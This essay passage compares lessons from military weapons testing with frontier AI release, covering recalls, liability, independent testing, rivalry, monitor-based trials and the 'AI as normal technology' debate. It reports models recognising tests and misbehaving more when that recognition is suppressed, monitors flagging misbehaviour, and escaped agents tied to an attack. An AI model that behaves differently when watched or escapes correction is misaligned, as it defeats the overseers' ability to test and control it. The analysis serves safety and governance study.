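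Withdrawing a system quickly does not undo the harm it has already done. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Other harms, such as the theft of a secret or a death caused by bad advice, cannot be repaired at all.

Copied weights are harder still to recall. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof chips that would hold the weights in encrypted form and could require an unexpired licence to run certain computations. Letting a licence lapse would then work like a recall. The chips do not yet exist in that form, and they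 would not help with weights already on ordinary hardware.

Users may also resist a withdrawal, so a system that can be switched off in an hour may stay on for months if people depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. The Pentagon was still moving work off Claude after a six-month deadline had passed.

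### Who can give orders?

In 2003, the Air Force issued an order that stopped Patriot from firing without permission. Commanders can restrict a weapon, retrain its crews and punish disobedience. An AI company has no such authority over the public, so safeguards that rely on discipline don't work for a general release. But a company can build limits into its product and close a customer's account, and these measures are often more dependable than an instruction that a tired crew must remember.

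AI companies also have fewer protections from lawsuits than the American military and its contractors. Service members generally cannot sue their government for injuries connected with their service. A contractor has a strong defence if it built a weapon to specifications the government had approved and disclosed the dangers it knew about. AI companies therefore have more reason to prevent harm that leads to lawsuits, at least up to the amount they could pay.

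AI companies also face more public scrutiny than the military does. OpenAI published many of Astra's failures on the day it launched the model. Two OpenAI employees publicly expressed worry about developments related to Astra, according to Transformer, which itself called the launch irresponsible. Serving officers are seldom free to voice such concerns in public, and the Pentagon does not publish its reviews of autonomous weapons. The lesson that secrecy lets faults persist therefore applies less to AI companies, although they still choose most of what outsiders see.

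The case for independent testers is stronger for frontier AI than for weapons. A major weapon can't enter full production without a report from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). AI developers face no equivalent requirement, and Apollo's three days with Astra were far too few to make up for its absence.

### Does national rivalry make delay as costly as in war?

The main justification for keeping Patriot, that going without it would be worse, is weaker for most AI releases. A commander who rejects an imperfect air-defence system may lose a base to the next missile, but when a company delays a model, it usually loses revenue or market position, and its customers keep using the previous version. The justification still holds to some extent for narrow uses, such as finding security flaws before criminals do.

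National rivalry could make the stakes more like those of war. Petrie and colleagues warn that states may feel forced to put frontier AI into military systems quickly to keep up with their rivals. But rivalry justifies a public release only if the release itself strengthens the country. A government can use a model before the public does, and public access lets rivals study the model.

Sales pay for the next model, so a long delay could indirectly leave a country's developers with less money for research, though a two-week pause is unlikely to. The more serious argument is that AI could speed up AI research, so a small lead would soon become a very large one. Petrie and colleagues mention this possibility and fear that it could provoke rivals into military action. But the advantage would come from using the model inside the company, before any release. An undetected fault would also be especially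 dangerous there, because the model would be helping to build its successors.

Rivalry thus closes much of the gap for models meant for military use or cyber defence, but little of it for models meant for general release. It does not improve the evidence. If Chinese models also recognise when they are being tested, both countries would be rushing to rely on systems whose test results they cannot fully trust.

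### What AI developers can do that weapon testers cannot

Having too few trials is a much smaller problem for AI than for the military, because AI trials cost little, at least when the failures are fairly common and easy to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models, had Astra and Sol each write the next step, and used another model to imitate the software tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). By comparison, the Army had about 44 engagements from which to judge Patriot's success in 1991.

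The method also draws on ordinary use, which reduces but does not remove the problem of artificial tests. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Mentions of a possible test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning contained such a mention, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

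Identical copies also have an advantage, because a model's weights reach the user unchanged, while many of the missiles that failed over Vietnam had been damaged in storage, transport or repair. The lesson about maintenance therefore barely applies to the weights, but it still applies to the tools, instructions and data around them.

Developers can also examine and alter a network's internal activity. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing internal signs that the model recognises a test modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of such findings, reports that internal readings suggested Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Anthropic reported that internal analyses of the later Mythos 5 could detect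 when the model represented its own reckless actions as transgressive. These readings can reveal suspicion that the written reasoning leaves out, but they cover only part of the network's activity, and outsiders rarely have the access needed to check them.

Gradual release adds to these advantages, provided that developers study the results of each stage before they widen access.

### Is AI a normal technology?

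Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can govern AI much as they have governed earlier inventions. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Careless companies can also fail in the market. Uber and Cruise abandoned their self-driving car programmes after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI models as an important engineering problem, and they note that defenders can inspect a model's internals.

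If they are right, most lessons from the military record apply to frontier AI with adjustments. But their essay leaves out military AI because of the field's secrecy and distinctive pressures, and Scott Sullivan has since argued that armed forces lack some of the constraints that slow civilian adoption.

Petrie and colleagues fear that states and companies racing for advantage could give AI systems so much autonomy that some escape human control entirely. The military record has no precedent for this, since no weapon in it worked out for itself how to avoid correction. Soldiers could still restart Patriot's computer despite its faulty clock, and Stuxnet spread only because people had programmed it to.

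The two views differ mainly over whether small failures will give people enough warning to prevent a large one. The incidents of 2026 partly support both. OpenAI stopped its escaped agents, repaired its systems and caught the next breach within minutes, which is how a normal technology becomes safer. But it connected its agents to the July attack only after the victim had disclosed the attack. Evaluation awareness could make future warnings rarer, because a developer can't repair faults that never appear in tests. So far, people have stopped the publicly known failures, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but there is less reason to be confident that the warnings will continue. The military habit of learning from disasters would not work if a failure prevented people from correcting it.

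| Difference | Military lesson affected | Direction for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| No single purpose | List the hazards, then rate each one | Weaker, unless the model has a narrow job |
| Recognises tests | Realistic trials find the faults | Weaker |
| Recognises tests | Trust the record of use over test scores | Stronger |
| One model, many users | Common software fails together | Stronger |
| Remote withdrawal | Faults stay in service for years | Weaker if the developer hosts the model, stronger for copied weights |
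| No command over users | Discipline enforces limits | Void for the public |
| No required outside tester | Testers should be independent | Stronger |
| Delay mostly costs revenue | Going without may be worse | Weaker, except for some military and cyber uses |
| Cheap trials and data from use | Tests are too few to reveal rare faults | Weaker |
| Possible loss of control | Learn from disasters afterwards | Void if nobody can correct the failure |
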